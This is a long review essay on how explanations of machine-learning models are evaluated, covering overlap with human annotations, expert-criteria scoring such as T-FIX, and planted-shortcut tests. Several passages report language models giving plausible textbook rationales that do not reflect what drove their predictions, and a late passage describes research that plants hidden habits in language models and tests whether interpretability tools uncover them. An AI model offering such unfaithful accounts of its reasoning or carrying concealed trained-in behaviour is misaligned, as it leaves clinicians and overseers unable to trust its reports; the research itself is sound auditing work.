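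The best combination was Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, with an ensemble of 30 neural networks. Its average IoU was 26.6% lower than the second group's in the July 2022 preprint (24.0% in the published version), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76.2% lower.

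The heat maps outperformed the radiologists on some conditions. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, their IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists', and they also did significantly better for collapsed lung tissue. These results reflect variation in radiologists' outlines at least as much as Grad-CAM's performance.

The comparison included only images on which the networks had correctly detected the finding, so that wrong predictions did not count against the heat maps. A second way of choosing the cut-off gave similar results.

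However, the networks were very good at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC (a standard measure of classification) of 0.969 out of 1, while the heat maps for these devices had an IoU of only 0.163. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the heat-map method causes the poor overlap. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*, a news summary of the study, nevertheless concludes that heat maps may not be ready for use.

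*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes a framework for assessing explanations in the medical devices that the agency regulates. The case study used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with one lesion, so the researchers knew exactly where every lesion was. They trained a detector on lesions with a radius of 7 mm and tested it on 5 mm ones so that it would make some mistakes. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see how the output changes, had a significantly higher IoU with the lesions than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's overall pattern of activity.

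These locations are exact but, like a radiologist's outline, they describe the image and not the detector.

### What the annotators were explaining

Annotators who highlight words are justifying a label, usually without having seen any model. In HateXplain, some workers justified labels that others had chosen, because Mathew and colleagues could not always arrange for the person who classified a post to do the highlighting.

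Highlights may also poorly reflect the annotator's thinking. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological research in which experimenters secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and people then gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. The paper is about written explanations from language models, but the same doubt applies to annotators who highlight words after choosing a label.

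Researchers who treat overlap as evidence about the model must assume that a model which predicts correctly does so for the reasons people would give. In its online catalogue of explanation metrics, DFKI, a German AI research centre, calls this the central assumption. DFKI also passes on the advice to score only inputs on which the model is both correct and confident. That helps separate bad explanations from bad predictions, but a classifier that detects pneumonia from a metal marker can also be correct and confident. DFKI adds that a model may have found valid evidence that the annotators did not mark.

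Results from ERASER show that the assumption can fail badly. In one type of model in the benchmark, the first part selects some words and the second part makes a prediction from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues therefore regard the selected words as faithful explanations by design. On e-SNLI, a version trained with human highlights scored 0.693 on IoU F1, while a version trained only on the labels scored 0.261. Their prediction scores were almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.903. If both models' explanations are faithful, the large difference in overlap reflects which words the models used, not how faithful the explanations are.

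The benchmark also includes comprehensiveness, a test of faithfulness that needs no annotations. Software deletes the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. Attention weights agreed with the annotators better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but deleting LIME's top-ranked words reduced the model's confidence more on all seven. A researcher who chose between the two methods by overlap would therefore often have picked the one that did worse on the deletion test.

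Lago and colleagues describe a case much like the marker map, in which a flawed classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heat map of this classifier would score badly on overlap with the tumour, so they conclude that plausibility and faithfulness need separate evaluations.

Their own procedure fits awkwardly with this. It tests consistency first (whether similar images get similar explanations), then plausibility, then faithfulness, and only methods that pass all three go on to tests with doctors. If a developer applied it to the flawed classifier, a method that correctly exposed the flaw could fail the plausibility test, and no doctor would see the heat map. The framework sets no pass marks, so developers could avoid this problem by treating low overlap as a reason to investigate the classifier. The problem would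 also matter less if they chose between methods using a detector they already knew to be sound.

### When annotators disagree

Even as a measure of plausibility, overlap depends on which annotator's marks are used as the reference. *Disagreeing Rationales* gives the example of a post attacking supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and marked six and five words. The third called it only offensive and marked eight words, including "idiot", which neither of the others had marked. The IoU between the third annotator's words and the five-word list is 4/9, or 0.44, so the third annotator's explanation would fail the usual 0.5 threshold if the five-word list were the reference.

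A majority vote does not really solve this problem. In this case it produces exactly the first annotator's six words and drops everything that only the third annotator marked. Across HateXplain, the average IoU between annotators is about 0.35. It is 0.67 for HateBRXplain, a similar dataset of Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, where two experts marked the words and chose between only two labels.

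How researchers combine annotations can change results considerably. *Disagreeing Rationales* tested one type of classifier on the Portuguese data with different versions of the human highlights. The classifier's IoU F1 was 0.716 with highlights decided by majority vote and 0.321 with every word that any annotator had marked, while its accuracy hardly changed. In English, the same switch lowered IoU F1 only from 0.539 to 0.484.

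People who agree on the reason can still highlight different words. *LiTEx* (2025) gave two annotators 201 e-SNLI items, each with its label and a written explanation, and asked them to highlight the words that supported the explanation. Their highlights had an IoU of 0.889 with each other but only 0.659 and 0.712 with e-SNLI's original highlights. Since the annotators already knew the reason, most of this difference probably comes from habits such as whether to include an adjective or mark a whole phrase.

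In other cases people have different reasons for the same answer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) compares the explanations annotators gave when they judged a statement against a text and against an image. In one example, the annotator answered "contradiction" both times, but for the text explained that the girl was playing and not learning a new program, and for the image that her parents were absent. The reverse was rare, with the same reasoning but different labels in 14 of 850 pairs.

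Because of this variation, Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluations of ambiguous or subjective tasks to accept multiple reference explanations and use metrics that suit the task and that domain experts have checked. Their argument is persuasive for hate speech, where people's backgrounds affect what they find hateful. It is weaker when there is a definite object to find, such as a lesion, although the radiologists' outlines show that experts can disagree about a lesion's edges.

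If an explanation only has to match one of several reference annotations, vague or lucky explanations will pass more often. One alternative is to weight each word by how many annotators marked it, which preserves their disagreement. But this requires several annotators per item, and with only two or three the weights are crude.

### Training a model to match the marks

Developers can train models directly for higher overlap. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) added a penalty to BERT's training that grows as its attention weights depart from the human highlights, then presented those same weights as the model's explanation. As they raised the penalty's strength from 0 to 100, IoU F1 on HateXplain rose from 0.019 to 0.572, and classification performance stayed about the same.

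The paper's abstract describes the improvement as 2.4 times better explainability. That figure compares an IoU F1 of 0.539, at a penalty strength of 10, with 0.222 for the best earlier system. This is a good result for overlap, but training optimised almost the same quantity that the test measured.

Evidence that the explanations became more faithful is mixed. The new system's comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly below the 0.447 that Mathew and colleagues had found for ordinary BERT attention. It did better on a companion test, which checks whether the model still makes its prediction when given only the highlighted words. On the Portuguese data, its IoU F1 of 0.716 was higher than that of most LIME and SHAP explanations of other models, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.454, compared with above 0.8 for most of theirs.

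This may be because the main version of the method trains only one of the 144 attention heads (sets of attention weights) in this size of BERT, so the rest of the network can still use other words. A developer could therefore get a display that closely matches human highlights while the classifier works much as it did before. In ERASER's two-part models, by contrast, training on highlights changed which words could affect the prediction.

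Training a model on human annotations does not always raise overlap. When Mathew and colleagues trained an older type of network this way, token F1 rose from 0.369 to 0.506 and AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841, while comprehensiveness barely changed. With BERT, both overlap scores fell. They had chosen the strength of the training signal to maximize classification performance rather than overlap. When such training does raise overlap, a high score on similar annotations mostly confirms that the training worked.

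### Overlap as a measure of plausibility only

DeYoung and colleagues claimed only that overlap with human highlights measures plausibility. They wrote that agreement does not establish whether the model relied on the highlighted text, and their benchmark includes separate tests of faithfulness. Much of the criticism therefore concerns how later papers describe their scores, particularly when they call the annotations ground truth or describe an increase in overlap as better explainability.

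Plausibility is worth measuring for some purposes. A content moderator reviewing hundreds of posts may work faster if the software highlights the words another moderator would have picked out, whether or not the classifier used them. Similarly, *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* argues that producing a plausible written rationale is a real achievement, because explanations also serve to communicate, but that LLMs should be credited with generating a rationale, not with explaining the decision.

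Some evidence also links overlap to people's preferences. DeYoung and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which people preferred the highlights of a model trained on human rationales to those of a model trained without them. This supports using overlap as a proxy for plausibility, though a preference between two sets of highlights is weaker evidence than a test of whether either set convinces anyone.

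A score used in this limited way still needs context. A token F1 of 0.6 would be close to human agreement on the Wikipedia questions in ERASER but well below it on the claim-checking data. Readers can tell these cases apart if a paper also reports the score for random highlights, the agreement between annotators and the cut-off it used.

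## Scoring explanations against expert knowledge

Overlap scores need new expert annotations for every image or text, because a radiologist's outline on one X-ray can't be used to judge an explanation of another. Researchers can instead show each explanation to a specialist. This is the most common approach in cancer imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reviewed 193 studies and found that 104 relied mainly on doctors' feedback to validate their explanations. Only ten relied on metrics, most of which measured the quality of the predictions rather than of the explanations.

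A cheaper option is to ask specialists once what they look for in a given kind of case, write down their criteria, and have software compare any number of explanations with those criteria.

### Groups of pixels and words that experts recognise

Feature attributions for images and text usually score single pixels or words, but specialists think in larger units, as when a surgeon looks for the gallbladder. In *The FIX Benchmark*, Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024) measure how closely a method's groups of features match the units experts use. (FIX stands for "Features Interpretable to eXperts".) They worked with specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine on six datasets, each with its own way of scoring a group from 0 to 1.

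Two of the datasets include outlines of the units. Surgeons outlined the organs in images of gallbladder operations, and a group's score is its intersection over union (IoU) with whichever organ it matches best. For chest X-rays, the researchers could not find images with both diagnoses and anatomical outlines, so they used an existing neural network to draw the outlines.

The other four datasets have no markings, so a formula expresses what the experts look for. Cosmologists, for example, look for voids (large regions with little matter) and clusters (dense regions) in maps of the universe's matter. A group of pixels scores well if it consists almost entirely of one or the other. In the politeness dataset, a group of words scores well if the words are close in meaning to a category from published research on politeness, such as apologies.

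The overall score combines the groups:

FIXScore = (1/d) × the sum of FeatureAlign(i) over all d features

FeatureAlign(i) = the average score of the groups that contain feature i, or 0 if no group does

Suppose an image has ten pixels. One group covers four of them and scores 0.5, another covers three others and scores 1, and the remaining three pixels belong to no group. The FIXScore is (4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 10 = 0.5. Repeating either group would not change the score, and adding a group that covers the three leftover pixels could raise it but not lower it.

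Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge, but some of their baselines did surprisingly well. On the surgical images, a single group containing the whole image scored 0.465, higher than the 0.364 for Segment Anything, a large model that divides images into objects. The IoU of the whole image with an organ is the share of the image that the organ fills, so a method that separates nothing can still score well if an organ is large. On the cosmology maps, random groups scored 0.551 and the best method 0.559. Methods are easier to distinguish on the chest X-rays, where random groups scored 0.043 and Quickshift, which joins similar neighbouring pixels, scored 0.342.

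Some evidence suggests that explanations built from units larger than single words suit specialists better. In *CHiRPE* (2026), five clinicians rated seven ways of presenting explanations from a system that analyses clinical text. On a seven-point scale for how well the format matched how they understood symptoms, plots of individual words averaged 2.0, bar charts of symptoms 4.2, and a graph with a written narrative 6.0. There were only five raters, and the researchers had designed the top-rated formats themselves, but the gap is large.

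A FIXScore, like overlap with a radiologist's outline, does not take into account the model whose predictions need explaining. A high score means only that an explanation built from these groups would use terms experts know.

### Scoring a written explanation claim by claim

In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), many of whom had worked on FIX, extended the idea to explanations in ordinary language. They point out that earlier studies could cover little by asking experts directly. In one study, seven physicians annotated just 18 explanations about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

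T-FIX has a list of criteria for each task. In the sepsis task, a language model reads the records from a patient's first two hours in an emergency department and predicts whether the patient is at high risk of developing sepsis within 12 hours. The list has nine criteria:

- an age of 65 or over
- at least two SIRS signs (abnormal temperature, heart rate, breathing or white-cell count, which together suggest inflammation throughout the body)
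- a high score on qSOFA, a quick check of breathing, blood pressure and mental state
- a high score on NEWS, a general early-warning score
- a rise in SOFA, a score for organ failure
- blood lactate of at least 2 mmol/L
- a shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) of at least 1
- low blood pressure
- an order for antibiotics or blood cultures within two hours

Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then grades the explanation in five steps:

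1. It splits the explanation into claims that each state one fact, and merges restatements so that repetition earns nothing.
2. It drops claims that the input does not support or that do not help to explain the prediction. On average, 76.8% of claims remain.
3. For each criterion, it gathers all the related claims into a group. A claim can belong to several groups.
4. It labels each group as a complete match with the criterion (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
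5. Each claim receives the best score among its groups, or 0 if it has none. The final score is the average over all the original claims, including the dropped ones.

In an invented example, a patient is 71, with a temperature of 38.9°C, a heart rate of 112 and a lactate level of 2.6. A model predicts a high risk and explains: "At 71, the patient is more vulnerable to sepsis. The temperature is 38.9°C and the heart rate is 112. Lactate is raised. The patient looks distressed." The grader would probably score it like this:

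| Claim | Related criteria | Label of the group | Claim's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being 71 increases vulnerability | Age | Complete | 1 |
| Temperature is 38.9°C | SIRS | Complete | 1 |
| Heart rate is 112 | SIRS; shock index | Complete; partial | 1 |
| Lactate is raised | Lactate | Partial, because it gives no value | 0.5 |
| The patient looks distressed | Dropped, because the record does not mention it | – | 0 |

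The total is 3.5 for five claims, so the score is 0.70.

Grouping the claims affects the score. SIRS requires two signs, so fever and heart rate would each be only a partial match if judged separately, and the explanation would score only 0.50. An early version of T-FIX did judge claims one at a time, until the experts objected that some criteria depend on several facts together.

The heart rate claim also partially matches the shock index, but the explanation leaves out blood pressure. Averaging the two labels would lower the claim's score to 0.75, even though the claim fully supports the SIRS criterion. Havaldar and colleagues prove that taking the maximum is the only rule that meets four conditions: a complete match earns full credit, a weaker match never reduces a claim's score, a claim with a single match keeps that match's score, and no claim scores higher than its best match. By the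 third condition, a claim with only its best match gets that match's score. By the second, adding weaker matches cannot lower the score, and by the fourth, the score cannot rise above the best match.

T-FIX does not penalise omissions. If the model had not mentioned distress, its explanation would have scored 3.5/4, or 0.875. If it had mentioned only the patient's age, it would have scored 1. A high T-FIX score therefore means most of what an explanation contains is relevant to experts, but the explanation may leave out most of what they would want to know. FIX, however, gives a zero to every feature the groups leave out. Individual explanations usually drew on three to five criteria. Havaldar and colleagues looked at coverage separately and found that scores tended to be higher on tasks where the models' claims were spread more evenly over the list of criteria.

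### What six language models scored

The current version of T-FIX tests six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the researchers accessed in January 2026. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Each model explained 100 examples from each of seven tasks under four kinds of prompt. The prompts ranged from a plain request to instructions that told the model to question itself or break the problem into parts. With six models and four kinds of prompt, each task has 24 average scores.

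| Task | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate two properties of the universe from a map of its matter | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Identify an astronomical object from its changing brightness | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Rate how polite a message is | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Name the emotion in a Reddit comment | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Mark where it is safe to cut in gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Predict cardiac arrest within five minutes | 0.22 | 0.68 |
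| Predict sepsis within 12 hours | 0.30 | 0.56 |

No model was best at everything, and the more elaborate prompts often lowered the scores. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that the medical tasks are harder because they require combining several pieces of evidence. That is probably part of the reason, but some lists of criteria are also more demanding than others. An explanation can meet one of the emotion criteria by mentioning that the writer used the word "thanks", while most of the sepsis criteria involve numerical thresholds.

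Scores also depend on which language model does the grading. The researchers regraded three of the tasks with two other language models. With GPT-5-mini as the grader, all six models scored higher on the cosmology maps than on gallbladder surgery. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only three did, and with Qwen2.5-VL only two. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.774 on the maps with GPT-5-mini as the grader and 0.468 with Qwen. The rankings were more stable, and the two Claude models came last on the maps with all three graders. T-FIX therefore seems safer for comparing models on one task with one grader than for comparing fields.

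Havaldar and colleagues also tested whether models that answer correctly give more expert-like explanations. Most correlations between T-FIX score and accuracy were weak or not statistically significant. With 100 examples per task, the study had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so it may have missed a weak correlation.

Explanations for wrong answers can score well. With a plain prompt, GPT-5-mini identified the astronomical object correctly only 19% of the time, but its explanations averaged 0.89. Even if every explanation for a right answer had scored 1, those for wrong answers would still have averaged about 0.87. One of the experts' complaints suggests how this can happen. A model had argued that an object was a type Ia supernova, a kind of exploding star, because its light faded at all wavelengths. The grader called this a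 complete match. Astronomers do use this kind of evidence, but the experts said that many short-lived events fade in the same way, so it did not single out a type Ia supernova.

### Who wrote the criteria, and who checked the grader

OpenAI's o3 model searched the literature and drafted a list of criteria for each task, with citations. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology and two in psychology) then removed, added and revised criteria until they were satisfied. They left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged.

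This may mean the drafts were good, but people given a finished list often accept items they would not have thought to include, and may not notice what is missing. Comparing the draft with lists that other experts wrote without seeing it would have been a stronger test. Havaldar and colleagues describe expert review of the drafted list as optional for anyone adding a new field. Without that review, the score would measure agreement with a language model's summary of the literature.

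To check the grader, six people reviewed its work on 35 explanations, five per task, with two reviewers for each. The reviewers were PhD students in machine learning who had co-written the paper, and the domain experts had taught them how to judge the explanations. The reviewers gave the grader full credit for correct work and half credit for partly correct work.

| Stage | Accuracy | Agreement between reviewers (Cohen's κ) |
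|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 94% | 0.72 |
| Dropping and grouping claims | 87% | 0.40 |
| Matching groups to criteria | 92% | 0.41 |

Cohen's κ is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Values around 0.4 are not impressive, and the value for sepsis was 0.35. However, κ can be low even when reviewers usually agree, because if nearly every label is "correct", they will agree most of the time by chance. In that case, their agreement is also weak evidence that the grader is right.

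The domain experts examined 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the grader. However, the medical prompts needed further revision after the interviews before agreement was high, so the interviews partly served to develop the grader rather than test it independently. The experts also found that one explanation of a cardiac prediction treated 30 as an advanced age, and that some surgical explanations described tissue that was not in the image.

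### Reciting the textbook

Language models learn from text that includes medical guidelines, so they can cite SIRS signs whether or not those signs affected the prediction. The T-FIX grader checks whether each claim helps to explain the prediction, but it has only the patient's record, the prediction and the explanation. The explanation in the invented example would score 0.70 even if the model had based its prediction on the patient's time of arrival.

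Havaldar and colleagues define expert alignment in terms of an explanation's stated claims, so the score can only assess those claims. They also suggest that a badly aligned explanation may rest on spurious features, but confirming that would require testing the model.

*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) compared a language model's explanations with both kinds of evidence. The model explained predictions of whether intensive care patients would die. In the 14 cases the researchers could check, the explanations scored 0.67 out of 1 for plausibility, and 93% supported the prediction. But their average agreement with the features SHAP ranked as most important to the prediction was only 0.17, and half mentioned none of those features. The sample is tiny, and SHAP only approximates what a model relies on, but this is the result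 one would expect if the language model was giving generally sensible reasons rather than the factors the predictor used.

*NEURON* (2026), a system that explains clinical predictions, also scores the two questions separately. One score checks an explanation's claims against clinical thresholds and guidelines. Another takes the most important features and measures what share of their total SHAP value belongs to those the explanation mentions. An explanation that only repeated textbook knowledge would do well on the first score and badly on the second. However, an explanation can easily inflate the second score by listing every feature.

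### When doctors rate the explanations

Doctors may want things from an explanation that a list of criteria leaves out. In *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* (2026), three physicians independently rated AI-generated explanations for 50 clinical cases on seven dimensions. The average rating was below the scale's midpoint of 3 on every dimension except conciseness, which averaged 3.13. Overall clinical usefulness averaged 2.07, and the link between the explanation and the evidence averaged 2.47. Counterfactual reasoning, meaning how the prediction would change if the facts were different, had the lowest average, 1.77. An explanation could score 1 on T-FIX without doing well on any of these dimensions.

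Three reviewers are too few to represent the profession, and their ratings varied considerably. But the ratings show that doctors can find explanations inadequate in several ways at once, which a single alignment score would not reveal.

The same paper includes an automatic score meant to reflect clinical guidelines. The score barely varied between patients (standard deviation 0.004), and removing it left the system's decisions unchanged in 15 of 18 tests. The researchers therefore do not regard it as a valid measure of whether the AI follows guidelines.

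Clinicians also seem to need explanations most when they disagree with the model. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician reported opening the explanation only when the predicted risk did not match their own impression of the patient. Seven of the clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* wanted explanations that fitted their own mental model. Four saw value in plausible explanations that might support or challenge their view, and a senior doctor said a plausible one would be a reason to "rethink". If the explanation only repeats textbook criteria, it could change a doctor's mind for reasons unrelated to the prediction.

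### The model that rated asthma patients as low risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a well-known conflict between a medical model and expert knowledge. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of their methods learned rules from patient records, including the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying, the opposite of what doctors would expect.

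The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the intensive care that lowered their death rate.

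Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. The team assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern, and knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But nobody could inspect the networks for similar patterns, which might exist if, for example, pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment. So the team chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method whose weights people could read and change.

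Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. They used a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.857 against 0.843, and it learned the asthma pattern again. Its curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected the same cause as for asthma, but wanted to investigate before changing those curves, which an expert can do by deleting or redrawing them.

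Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma pattern made its predictions more accurate. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what will happen without that care.

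An expert-alignment score could have hidden this problem. Suppose a language model explained a low-risk prediction for a young patient with asthma. An explanation saying that asthma lowers the risk would contradict expert knowledge and score 0. One that mentioned only the patient's age and normal breathing rate could score 1. A developer who chose by score would pick the second explanation, which conceals the dangerous rule about asthma.

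### Four reasons for a conflict with experts

When an explanation conflicts with what experts believe, the model may be flawed, the explanation may misdescribe the model, the experts' knowledge may be incomplete, or the experts may disagree with one another.

The asthma model described the data correctly but was flawed for its intended use. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose flaws had a less obvious cause. They trained it to predict ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer, and surveyed five clinicians about how each feature should affect survival. For nine features, including age and tumour stage, they concluded that a higher value should never improve a patient's chances. Yet as several of these features increased, the model's predictions rose and fell erratically, even though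 it had learned from more than 68,000 patients.

The researchers then trained a second version that had to follow the clinicians' expectations. Both versions had an AUROC of 0.77, so it was sensible to use the clinicians' knowledge to choose between them. But this training forces the model to agree with the clinicians even when they are wrong, and would also remove a genuine pattern that they had not expected.

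Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians could distinguish the two versions using only their explanations. Six clinicians compared pairs of SHAP charts for 216 patients, without knowing how the models differed, and chose the better prediction. The difference was more apparent to them when the two models' reasoning about a patient diverged more. Experts may therefore miss a flaw when the models differ only slightly.

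Caruana and colleagues could rule out a misleading explanation because the rule and the curves were the models themselves. When the explanation is a heat map or a paragraph of text, someone has to check the model's behaviour separately. To do this, Vallon and colleagues set one feature, such as tumour stage, to each possible value for every patient and plotted the average prediction at each value. If an explanation describes a strange effect that does not appear in such a test, the fault is most likely in the explanation.

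Expert knowledge can also be incomplete. In the pneumonia project, medical experts had divided measurements such as age into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. When Caruana and colleagues gave their newer model these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUROC fell by about 0.01. This small loss suggests that the exact values contained useful information that the ranges left out. In chess, researchers have found concepts in a program's play that were new even to top players. Scoring explanations against a list of what experts already look for would give no credit to an explanation based on such a discovery.

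Disagreement between experts is harder to build into a score. Vallon and colleagues kept only the effects on which most of their five clinicians agreed, then discussed those with one main collaborator. Jin and colleagues leave disagreement between experts to future work. In T-FIX, users can replace one expert's list with another's, which may change an explanation's score. The experts in that project agreed on the lists, but those who reviewed the sepsis task still felt that doctors reason more flexibly than the criteria allow. An explanation can therefore conflict with the written criteria and still make sense to the experts who approved them.

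## Tests for when the correct explanation is unknown

To test whether a model works the way an explanation suggests, researchers have to experiment on the model or its inputs. They can plant a cue in the training data, use tasks or functions whose rules they already know, scramble the model's weights, or delete parts of the input.

### Planting a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, like the metal marker in the X-ray example. Researchers can plant a shortcut and then check whether an explanation method finds it.

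Researchers first have to confirm that the trained model relies on the shortcut, because models do not learn every shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired five kinds of sound with a background sound during training, such as birds with wind, then tested the models with and without the background. Removing it significantly hurt performance for four of the pairs. In the fifth, there was no sign that the model had learned to associate dogs with clocks, so an explanation that ignored the clock would have been correct.

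How strongly a model relies on a feature also varies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set, then tested the model on ships with the same patch. As the share rose, the model became less accurate on both patched ships and unpatched dogs. A test that used only one share might have used one too low for the model to rely on the patch.

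Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the most thorough version of this experiment in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and linked one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To measure whether a model relied on one of these signals, they took images that lacked the signal and that the model had assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the prediction switched to the linked class. They classed a model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

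They then compared heat maps from four methods with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. They measured structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For models that relied on the tag in hand X-rays, the maps averaged between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But maps for normal models, which ignored the tag, still averaged between 0.46 and 0.61 when the tag was in the image. On the dog photographs, one method's maps were slightly closer to the ideal map for normal models (0.76) than for models that relied on the tag (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

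Adebayo and colleagues also tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image. Others saw the training images that had most influenced the model, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept named in advance. The table gives the median ratings.

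| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that no method was effective when people did not know what to look for, and that when people did know, only TCAV led them to reject the faulty model. But among people given no warning, those who saw heat maps or TCAV scores gave the shortcut model a median rating one point lower than the normal model, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The lower rating was a 3, the middle of the scale, so the explanations seem to have made people less sure without helping them identify what was wrong.

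Whether someone recommends a model is also an indirect measure of whether they have spotted a shortcut. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion, that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models that have learned a shortcut with explanations of models that have not. A hospital checking its only classifier has no version known to be free of the shortcut to compare it with, so a difference that software can detect between two models may not help.

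### From planted causes to ordinary models

A planted shortcut is usually a single strong cue, while an ordinary model may rely on many weaker cues that nobody has thought of. A method that finds planted shortcuts may therefore miss these weaker cues.

Researchers who study language models often plant a hidden habit through extra training, then measure whether a tool helps an investigator discover it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took three tools that had helped in such tests, all of which read the model's internal activity, and applied them to odd behaviour that had arisen without planting. Another language model predicted whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from one of the tools. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant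 part of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs stated a causal link between them for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

The two kinds of test differ both in whether someone planted the behaviour and in the task, which is predicting the effect of a change in one and discovering a secret habit in the other. The contrast is still a reason for caution. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a training method that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

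Researchers can sometimes confirm a suspected shortcut in an ordinary model without planting one. *UNMASK* (2026), a system for checking text classifiers, looks for training examples that contain the suspected cue but don't have the label associated with it. If the model predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, it probably relies on the cue.

### Tasks with known rules

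Another approach is to generate the labels from a rule. For example, a chemist could label molecules by whether they contain a certain ring of carbon atoms, and expect explanations to highlight the ring. But a model may predict the labels without using the rule. If the molecules with the ring are also heavier than the rest, a model could get every label right from weight alone. A faithful explanation of that model would highlight atoms all over the molecule, and would score lower as a result.

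Sixt and colleagues dealt with this problem by measuring what their model had learned. Their software, Two4Two, draws animals made of blocks. "Peekies" have one pair of legs moved inwards and "Stretchies" have it moved outwards, but some animals have legs in between and could be either. The researchers gave these ambiguous animals colours that helped identify them. They also made Stretchies' blocks rounder, but only when their legs already identified them, so shape added no information. The background colour was random.

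Because the software can redraw an animal with only one property changed, the researchers could see how each property affected the trained model.

| Property | Predictions that flipped when it changed | Share of the change in the model's score that a straight line accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 |
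| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

The model had learned to use the shape of the blocks, even though shape was not needed to predict the labels. Changing the background colour flipped predictions almost as often as changing the shape, but in no consistent direction. Anyone who checked explanations against the labelling rule would have marked an explanation wrong for mentioning shape.

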